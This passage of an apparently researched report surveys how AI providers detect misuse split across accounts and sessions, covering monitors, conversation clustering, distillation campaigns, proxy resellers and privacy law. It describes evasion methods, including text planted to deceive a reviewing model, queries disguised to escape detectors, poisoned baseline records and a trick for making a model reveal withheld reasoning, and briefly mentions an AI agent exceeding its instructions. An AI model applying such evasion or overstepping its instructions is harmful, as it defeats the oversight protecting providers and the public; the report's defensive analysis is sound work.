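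The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82 percent) in which testers planted text to deceive the reviewer, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. Detection rates may be lower in a live service, because the testers kept returning to a limited set of exercises. An operator who makes one careful attempt leaves fewer related requests to match.

### Grouping all traffic from time to time

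A provider can also collect conversations first and group them later. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses for this. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done, and the system turns each summary into an embedding. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, which sorts them into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its cluster. A model then gives each cluster a title and arranges the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse.

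To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or about one twentieth of a cent per conversation.

Clio found a large group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude.

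Several of these operations used formats that simple text matching would have missed. They were also large, and Clio works best on large operations. If it sorted a million conversations into 5,000 clusters, each would hold 200 on average. Even if all fourteen conversations about the phishing kit were in one cluster of that size, they would make up only 7 percent of it, and the cluster's title would probably describe ordinary web development. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

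Periodic grouping is also too late to stop a quick job. If a provider ran it weekly, the phishing operator could finish before the first run. But analysts have time to investigate a cluster before they act, and they do not need to know in advance what kind of misuse to look for. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts because of a Clio cluster, and in safety investigations only authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

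### When thousands of strangers have the same task

Students doing the same exercise share a task signature, and so do the thousands of customers using a popular agent tool that sends similar requests for each of them.

Large clusters of this kind will often reach the reviewer in Brown and colleagues' system. If 1 percent of harmless requests score above 0.4, independently of each other, a cluster of 50 harmless requests has a 1.4 percent chance of containing at least three that score that high, which would put the total above 1.2. For a cluster of 1,000, the chance is 99.7 percent.

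The reviewer then has to recognise that the requests are harmless, which may be difficult if they come from a hacking course. Two hundred students attacking the same practice server would produce similar attack steps in many sessions, and the reviewer's instructions treat that as strong evidence of misuse. A provider could reduce false alarms by giving the reviewer a list of known exercises, or by checking whether the target is a practice server or a real company's portal.

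Agent tools can also make unrelated tasks look alike, because a coding tool, for example, may attach the same long instructions to every request. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an embedding is nine parts tool instructions and one part user's task, and that two users' tasks have nothing in common. The similarity of their requests is still 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.99. If the provider removes the tool's instructions before computing the embeddings, the similarity falls to 0. Clio's summaries should avoid much of this problem, because they describe what the user wanted.

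Templates repeated at high volume also call for caution. A fixed prompt helped expose one large distillation campaign, but thousands of customers may use a template that came with a popular tool. An unpublished template that appears on 29 new accounts is much better evidence of a single operator.

#### How similar harmless groups limit detection

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied this problem using real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The detector profiles the topics each account asks about, compares them with recent ordinary traffic, and looks for accounts whose topics differ from that traffic in the same direction. Khilar added simulated distillation campaigns of 50 accounts and tested the detector on 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it.

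In every week, the best version caught the campaigns that sent questions from a mathematics dataset, with false alarms about 2 percent of the time. Detectors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in earlier tests. But the detector also raised an alarm every time ten harmless accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, and 34 percent of the time when three accounts did. A company comparing AI models before buying one might run such a test from several accounts.

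A better detector can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a harmless group whose requests look just like a campaign's appears in a share *π* of weeks. Any detector that uses only the requests will flag that group as often as it flags a real campaign. If the provider accepts false alarms in a share *α* of weeks, the detector can catch at most *α*/*π* of campaigns. For example, if *α* is 1 percent and *π* is 20 percent, it can catch at most 5 percent of campaigns.

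Operators can try to look like ordinary users, but they may gain less by doing so. When the simulated campaigns used questions close to those of real users, the detector caught them in at most 4 percent of the 17 weeks. To see what an operator would gain, Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model's score on a mathematics test by at most 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for the easily detected campaign. The difference is a rough measure of what an operator loses by disguising its requests, though only for one small model and one subject. A relay does not have this problem, because its customers continually supply genuine requests.

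Khilar's tests also had far more misuse than a real service would. The 50 accounts made up at least 14 percent of those the detector examined. When the campaign's share was 2.5 percent or less, no detector both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns.

The provider also has to protect the records it uses to define normal traffic. If a campaign is already growing during the weeks used to set the threshold, the detector treats part of it as normal. In one test this reduced the best detector's success rate from 98 to 32 percent. Khilar recommends keeping unchanged copies of older records alongside the recent ones.

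### Starting from a known case

Matching is easier when the provider already has one confirmed example. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, studied companies that run several AI services but may not share users' prompts between them. When one service detects an attack prompt, it removes personal details, computes an embedding of the remaining text and reduces each number in the embedding to one bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. It then flips some bits at random and sends the resulting fingerprint to the other services, which compare it with fingerprints of their own prompts.

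The random flips make the original text harder to recover but leave enough information to match fingerprints. Suppose each fingerprint has 1,000 bits and each service keeps a bit unchanged with 88 percent probability. Two fingerprints of the same prompt will agree on about 790 bits, while two unrelated ones will agree on about 500. In a large test, the system matched attacks with 79.2 percent accuracy, about 93 percent of its accuracy without the privacy steps. A match can reveal that an attack has reached another service, even if the attacker uses a new account there.

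Known accounts can help in a similar way. When one of Khilar's detectors raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. If the provider already knew 30 percent of the campaign's accounts, perhaps from a shared card, comparing topics recovered 96 to 100 percent of them. That result is optimistic because the test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

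*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) extended such lists using only when requests started and finished. SynchroTrap looked for accounts that act together, but accounts run by a fixed number of programs tend to take turns. Suppose eight programs use 40 accounts, and each program always has one request running. Exactly eight accounts are then busy at any moment. If 40 unrelated customers are each busy a fifth of the time, an average of eight are also busy at once, but the number typically varies by about 2.5 in either direction.

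Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, this method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several ways of dividing the work. The tests included records of up to 3,069 real accounts, to which Khilar had added simulated campaigns. Searching the same records for hidden groups failed when no accounts were known in advance, and some ways of organising the work leave no timing pattern.

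Timing also cannot show why accounts share the same programs. Khilar simulated a company that spread its work over ten of its own API keys, and its traffic looked just like a campaign's. This pattern is normal among one organisation's keys but would be worth investigating across ten accounts with different names and payment cards.

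## Which links exposed the campaigns that AI companies have reported?

Khilar simulated campaigns, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports of real ones, which describe two kinds of link. One kind connects accounts to each other, such as a prompt that thousands of them send. The other connects the group to a named operator, for instance when request metadata (technical details that accompany a prompt) matches one of the operator's employees. A provider can detect distributed misuse with the first kind alone and needs the second only to accuse somebody of it.

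Most of the largest cases are distillation campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the same three. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another, which began in July 2026.

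The companies seldom say how they first noticed a campaign, so the fourth column lists what they say the accounts had in common, and the fifth lists their evidence for who was behind them.

| Source | Alleged operator | Accounts and exchanges | What the accounts had in common | Evidence for the operator's identity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers | Banned accounts |
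| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Hundreds of accounts, over 3.4 million exchanges | Repetitive prompts aimed at a few skills | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles | Banned accounts |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Repetitive prompts aimed at a few skills | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans | Banned accounts |
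| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July | A fixed prompt added to each request | None specified | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July | In one ten-day period, a network of 5,380 proxy accounts | None specified | Disrupted the campaign |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 273 accounts in ten days, over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 | Requests to clean up captured reasoning | None specified | Disrupted the campaign |
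| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 1,500 accounts, over 400,000 exchanges | Replayed conversations from Xiaomi's own users | None specified | Disrupted the campaign |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 15,000 users | A similar way of extracting hidden reasoning | None published | Banned accounts |
| Anthropic, September | A Chinese dating-app studio | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Mostly proxy networks | None specified | Banned throwaway organisations and employees' accounts |

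Anthropic says it attributed the September distillation campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but it gives much less of its evidence than it did in February.

### From a repeated prompt to a named company

Anthropic's February report includes an example of the kind of prompt it saw, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

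Grouping by task works well for distillation because a company that wants training data on one skill has to request that skill many times. The phishing operator, by contrast, needed each piece only once.

DeepSeek's accounts also acted in sync. Anthropic thought they were load balancing, or spreading requests over many accounts to make the work faster, more reliable and less noticeable. Some of the accounts shared payment methods, the only payment link that Anthropic reports in any of its distillation cases. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest of the three in February, with about 1 percent of the exchanges, and there is no sign that payment records helped expose the two larger ones.

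Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. MiniMax exposed its campaign by redirecting nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is weak evidence against any one account. It is stronger evidence of coordination in a group of accounts that were already sending the same kinds of prompt.

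Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure to identify the operators, and in some cases asked other companies that had seen the same actors. It has not said what the metadata contained, so outsiders can't judge how strong the matches were. A work email address would nearly prove who an operator was, but a job title or time zone would fit many people.

OpenAI drew a similar connection that month in a memo to US lawmakers. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Just Security reports that OpenAI said these employees had written code to access US models.

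### How little each account may do

Published totals allow a rough estimate of traffic per account. Two of the rows below use other sources. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports the Alibaba figures for April to June, which come from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on June 10. The OpenAI figures come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

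| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
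| OpenAI's case, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout. If operators replaced accounts along the way, the average for the accounts in use at any moment was higher.

Even so, the differences are large. A limit of 200 exchanges a day would have stopped the average account in the first two rows but not in any other row. Many programmers send an AI model more than 13 requests a day. Moonshot's accounts look harmless individually, but together they sent 30,000 requests a day, so a provider that had grouped them would have seen a very large customer.

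In OpenAI's case, each user's history would have contained about four relevant prompts. OpenAI grouped the users by what they were trying to extract. The users moved protected reasoning data from one conversation to another to make the model reveal text that it normally withholds. Such a prompt is suspicious by itself, so an ordinary monitor that knew the technique could probably have flagged many of these users without grouping them. Grouping showed the campaign's size and how fast it was growing, from 4,000 users to 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

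It isn't clear how long OpenAI took to notice the activity. Johnson writes that the company first spotted low-level activity on July 1. OpenAI's post dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but investigators may have found it later, when they searched old logs. So the delay could be anything up to about four weeks.

OpenAI also fixed the bug that had let users decrypt one conversation's data in another. Such a fix works against every account, including those the company never linked to the campaign.

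### Proxy networks with several customers

Many of these accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, such as the transfer stations that resell Claude to Chinese customers. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

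Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This makes it harder to treat a cluster as having one operator, because the proxy service controls the accounts while the AI company writes the prompts.

Suppose two AI companies each split their prompts evenly between two proxy services, which have 100 accounts each. If the model provider groups accounts by network and device, it gets one cluster per service, each containing both companies' work. That grouping is right for closing a proxy service. If the provider wants to work out what one company has taken, the right grouping is by the prompts themselves, which gives one group of requests per company, spread across both services.

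Anthropic appears to use metadata and signs of irregular activity to find proxy accounts, then try to attribute the activity to a particular organisation instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

Prompts are a weaker link when a relay carries real people's requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their models' work. It also says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The customers were doing many unrelated jobs, so their requests lacked the repetition that exposes ordinary distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek selected users of certain coding tools, which would make their requests somewhat similar, but many honest customers use the same tools.

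Two of the September cases show how a company can avoid the links. SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It didn't need its own account to do this, so no unit of aggregation at Anthropic could have connected the purchase to SenseTime.

MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax set it up to harvest training data. That is plausible, though a purely commercial reseller might also stock only American models because its customers can't buy them directly. Anthropic does not say how it discovered who owned the shell company. A provider that grouped organisations by card or device could easily have missed the link to MiniMax.

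### The US advisory and the replies

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

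The agencies recommend watching for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs are all visible in a single account, and would help to find accounts like Alibaba's at its peak but not Moonshot's, which made six requests a day. For campaigns that span many services, the advisory recommends correlating activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and the gateways that forward requests to several models.

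The advisory is less useful as evidence than Anthropic's February account. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the models they copied and the skills they wanted, but no accounts or linking signals. It also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have just given the wrong end date, but the error is a reason not to treat the advisory as a careful check on the companies' claims.

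Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter, according to Euronext. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation and reported no answer. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to companies doing it on a huge scale and against the terms of service.

### Cases that began with one suspicious request

Some investigations start with a request flagged by an ordinary session monitor rather than a pattern across accounts. The platform for virologists whose accounts Anthropic banned in May 2026 came to light when a safety classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Because it named a military research institute, investigators looked further and, by linking accounts,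 found a platform that served dozens of researchers.

Anthropic's classifiers did not block the reseller account's conversation involving a smallpox-related grant application. Investigators instead traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. A shared proxy address is usually weak evidence because strangers use the same ones, but it is stronger evidence when the address has a history of mass-produced accounts. Anthropic could make this connection only because it had kept records of the earlier ban.

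OpenAI had other evidence in two influence operations that it describes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. It banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity prices. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, the accounts also requested code to automate logins on several social media platforms. They had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed the operation's security.

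Users in the second cluster wrote short comments and made political cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) notes that they wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. They also edited work reports and wanted help designing systems to monitor social media.

Far too many innocent people write in the same language and use VPNs for those traits to link accounts. The work reports are much better evidence. An ordinary person with strong views on tariffs doesn't write progress reports about posting them, so such a report points to an organisation and often to its purpose. A social media platform would normally see only the finished posts, but an AI provider may also see the reports if the operators use its service for both.

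The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is less useful for choosing a unit of aggregation, because Anthropic did not say how the attackers spread their work across accounts. Their technique for running attacks with AI has also become less useful as a link. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated adopt the same technique, and anyone can download tools that reproduce much of it.

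Differences in tools can also mislead investigators. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates appeared unconnected and used their own software, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. A provider that matched only code or templates would probably have treated them as separate operations.

### Which units recur

Sets of similar tasks and clusters of accounts appear repeatedly in the distillation cases. Similar prompts show what an operator is collecting, and network or infrastructure links show which accounts a proxy service runs. The organisation matters more for enforcement. When Anthropic acted against the dating studio, for example, it removed a group of throwaway organisations and the accounts that employees held directly.

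Payment methods appear as a link only in DeepSeek's February campaign. Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards, which may be why Anthropic mentions no payment link there.

Anthropic never says that one user's accumulated record exposed a distillation campaign, which is not surprising given averages as low as six requests a day. It also doesn't mention a list of capabilities like Isak and Dressman's. In describing distillation campaigns, it doesn't mention shared phone numbers or devices either, although the "request metadata" and "infrastructure indicators" it cites could include device details.

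A unit of aggregation may work well in practice even if the companies' reports don't mention it. A company that catches operators by matching their devices has good reason not to disclose this, because the next operator would change devices. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

### What company reports leave out

Reports of caught campaigns exaggerate how often operators make detectable mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical 100 campaigns are running and half of them reuse payment cards. The provider catches 80 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest, so it reports 45 campaigns, of which 40 reused cards. A reader would conclude that 89 percent of operators reuse cards, when the true share is 50 percent.

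Companies also choose which of the cases they detect to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Such a report is unlikely to include an operator with five accounts and a phishing kit, so readers can learn much more about large campaigns than about small ones from the published cases.

Even basic counts are hard to compare. In its June letter, Anthropic attributes almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba. In the September report, it mentions two main pools, one with nearly 5,000 accounts, and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic does not explain how these figures relate, but they could all be right. An operator who used 3,500 accounts at a time and replaced all of them six times would have used 24,500 in total. The exchange counts of 28.8 million and 151 million cover overlapping periods,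 so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The companies also have their own interests in making these accusations, since they compete with the businesses they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for US export controls on AI chips. The accusations are more credible because both companies and the US agencies point to some of the same culprits. But the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data, in which case their advisory is not independent confirmation.

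None of Anthropic's reports on distillation gives a false positive rate or the number of bans the company reversed, which is the most important omission for choosing a unit. If 2 percent of the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba letter belonged to people outside the campaign, 500 customers would have been wrongly accused, and the headline figure would still be 25,000.

A grouping can be broad enough to cover many separate projects. In Anthropic's biology cases, investigators searched 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

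## What does linking accounts cost in privacy?

Anthropic's biology investigators had to look through a good deal of innocent research. Every unit of aggregation involves a similar intrusion on privacy, because nearly everyone whose data the provider collects, keeps and compares has done nothing wrong.

### What each unit requires

| Unit | What the provider needs | Whose data it compares | What a leak or court order could reveal |
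|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Past sessions, or a record drawn from them | One customer's own | What a person has asked over months |
| Organisation | Requests from its staff, programs and app users | Everyone in one organisation | What colleagues or an app's users asked |
| Payment method | Card fingerprints or bank details | All paying customers | The legal name behind a chat |
| Cluster | Devices, network addresses and times of activity | All customers | Which accounts belong to the same person |
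| Similar tasks | The text of requests, or embeddings of it | All customers | What people wrote |

A provider that follows accounts does not have to keep everything its customers wrote. Once a model has read a session, Isak and Dressman's detector needs only a few bits per user, so the provider could delete the conversation. The bits would still be sensitive, because a 1 for part of an incendiary device amounts to an accusation. If the provider has deleted the text, neither the customer nor an analyst can check whether the accusation is right.

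A card fingerprint contains no name, but the provider or its payment processor usually has the cardholder's name on file. Someone who signs up under a nickname to ask about an illness or a divorce becomes identifiable when the provider links the chats to the billing record. Linking the chats to an identity document identifies the person with more certainty.

Linking accounts through device and network data does the most harm to people who keep accounts separate for good reasons. A journalist may have a separate account for work with a confidential source, and somebody hiding from a violent partner may have one the partner doesn't know about. The link itself harms them, even if the provider never acts on it.

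Most of the links would be between accounts that belong to innocent people. Suppose 25,000 honest people on a service have two accounts each, and 100 malicious operators have five each. Matching accounts by device would reveal 25,000 pairs that belong to honest people and 1,000 that belong to operators, so 96 percent of the links would be between honest people's accounts.

Grouping by task can also expose names, because people include them in their requests, for instance when they paste in a letter. Storing embeddings instead of text gives limited protection. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92 percent of short passages word for word from their embeddings. Gill and colleagues add random bit flips to their fingerprints to make this recovery harder.

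### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A hashed phone number is still covered if the provider can connect it to someone, so hashing reduces the risk but doesn't remove the legal duties. Three of the law's tests matter most for linking accounts.

Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not later use it for an incompatible one. A provider that collects card details only for billing, and years later decides to use them to link accounts, has to show that the new use is compatible. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, what people would expect and how the new use could affect them. The provider has a stronger case if it announced the use from the start. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's privacy policy lists preventing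 fraud, illegal activity and misuse among its uses of personal data, including prompts.

Data minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires. If a shared payment card is enough to connect two accounts, the provider has little reason to compare their devices as well. A related rule limits how long the provider may keep the data.

The provider also needs a legal basis for linking accounts, and the usual one for security work is legitimate interest. The provider must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the customers' rights must not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble accepts processing that is "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud", and it also recognises network security. These cover the detection of a phishing kit well. For other misuse, such as work on a more transmissible virus, the provider has to make its own case that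 its interest is legitimate, though that should not be difficult.

Necessity is harder to show. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Meta combining Facebook data with data from other services and websites, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work as well. In the phishing example, the provider can connect accounts 1 to 3 by card. To find accounts 4 and 5, it could match devices across all its customers or search their recent requests for the staff portal's name. Both methods cover every customer, but the search leaves a record only of accounts that mention the portal, so the provider could defend it more easily.

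The GDPR bans processing data about health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation on the basis of legitimate interest alone. A separate exception must also apply, such as explicit consent. A monitor that processes everyone's requests will inevitably process some of this data, so grouping requests by task is legally awkward even though it needs no identity data.

OpenAI acts as a data processor for its business customers, which means it handles their data on their behalf. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. Comparing one bank's requests with another's to catch a third party could easily count as such a use unless both banks' contracts provide for it.

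### How long the evidence lasts

A provider can aggregate only the data it has kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers retention for consumer accounts, its *API and data retention* covers retention for programs that connect to its models, and OpenAI publishes similar terms for developers.

| Arrangement | Prompts and answers the provider ordinarily keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Chats, which it deletes from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes them |
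| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days of prompts and answers |
| Anthropic, older zero-retention contracts | None after it has returned the answer |
| OpenAI, standard developer terms | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts and answers |
| OpenAI, zero-retention terms | None in the monitoring logs, except images that may show child sexual abuse |

Anthropic keeps material much longer once its automated systems flag it. It may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. For consumer accounts, it keeps the safety scores for up to seven years.

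These exceptions do little against distributed misuse, because most of its sessions trigger no flag. The phishing operator could delete all fourteen conversations at the end of the week, and within a month Anthropic would no longer have the text. A 30-day record is long enough to catch an operator who finishes in a week, but if the operator requested one of the five pieces every two weeks, the record would never contain more than three.

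Under zero-retention contracts, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It could therefore count weak flags across an organisation's sessions, but it could not reread the unflagged requests to check whether together they form a toolkit for misuse.

#### The dispute over zero retention

Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026, when its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that it would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform. The company argued that it could not detect misuse spread across sessions and accounts if it analysed each interaction and immediately discarded it. It added that thieves were using credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to spot without a record of normal traffic.

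Banks, law firms and healthcare companies objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement because they have their own duties to keep data confidential. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI offered business customers an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report from the week before in which Anthropic called retention "essential" and predicted that customers would dislike it.

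Anthropic changed its approach in September with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. During that period, Anthropic went without evidence it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

#### Monitoring data the provider does not hold

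Under the new system, now in public beta, a business stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitor reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns across requests. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" for the business's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the case contains no prompts or answers and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot review the conversations.

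OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look across related interactions and send the company only each alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share content with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

An alert to the customer works well against a rogue employee, a stolen key or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. When the customer's owner is the operator, the alert does harm because it warns the operator. In that case the provider needs its own signal. OpenAI's category and severity may be enough to justify a restriction, but not to show which accounts elsewhere belong to the same operator.

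Each company's text is also stored separately, probably under separate keys, so a campaign spread over several organisations is likely to be harder to find than one inside a single organisation. If the phishing operator's accounts were consumer accounts, these systems would not cover them. OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers, and users of its consumer plans keep their existing data settings.

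OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers. It may keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and have people read them, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand. The notice prevents silent changes to a business's contract, but it also gives dishonest customers time to leave.

Customers have to trust that the monitor does only what the provider promises. Confidential computing can help by running the monitor on hardware that keeps the data hidden even from the machine's owner. Remote attestation then gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents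 and software updates. Updates are a problem because the customer has verified only the old program.

### Hashing identifiers and changing the key

A provider that wants to compare phone numbers or devices can store them as keyed hashes, as payment processors do with card numbers.

Hashing phone numbers with a secret key protects customers from a thief who lacks the key, but not from the provider. Anyone with the key can hash a known phone number and find its accounts, and a court could order the provider to do so. Even without the key, anyone who obtains the table of hashes can see which accounts share a phone number.

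Changing the key every month and deleting the old one limits how much history anyone can link. The same phone would have one hash in May and another in June, so nobody could link accounts across the two months. The provider also couldn't recognise an operator it had banned in May. To solve this, it could keep the May key for a short list of banned operators and check new sign-ups against that list only. Nobody could match everyone else's May records with later ones.

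### Summaries and minimum cluster sizes

Anthropic's Clio shows what a system for grouping tasks can hide from its analysts. Tamkin and colleagues built in four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster also leaves out private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

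In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. The researchers defined private information to include even details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

An audit of this size cannot rule out rare leaks. If private details survived in one cluster in 10,000, a test on 5,000 conversations would very probably miss them. The researchers say formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. One such guarantee, k-anonymity, requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others.

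The protections also make misuse harder to find. A minimum number of accounts would hide the phishing kit, because its five accounts are the kind of small group the rule is meant to protect. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it therefore drops the minimum sizes and the final audit, and relies mainly on limiting which staff can see the results. The published privacy figures describe Clio as a research tool, so they are not evidence that it protects privacy when used in investigations.

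### Proving that each account has a different person

Personhood credentials take a different approach, limiting how many accounts one person can open. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The person's phone then stores a secret.

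To open an account, the phone combines the secret with the name of the AI service to make a pseudonym. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid credential produced the pseudonym and reveals nothing else. A person always gets the same pseudonym at one service but a different one at another. If one person opened all five phishing accounts, the provider would see the same pseudonym five times but would not learn the person's name. Even the issuer could not tell where the person had used the credential.

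This would avoid the device records of a million customers, but it would also link the journalist's two accounts. A provider could prevent that by letting each person have, say, three pseudonyms that nobody can connect. The operator would also get three, so the five phishing accounts would require credentials from two people, and a campaign with 100 identities would require credentials from 34 people.

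People can sell or lend credentials, and a person who obtains one from each of several issuers can pass as several people. A strict issuer reduces the second problem but excludes people without documents. The design deliberately prevents linking across companies, so it cannot reveal an operator who uses one AI service for the login page and another for the email. It also leaves open how to treat a company whose programs connect without a person present.

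### Comparing lists between companies

Two AI companies can use private set intersection to look for an operator with accounts at both. It shows them the entries their customer lists have in common and keeps the rest hidden. If they exchanged full lists instead, each would learn about millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

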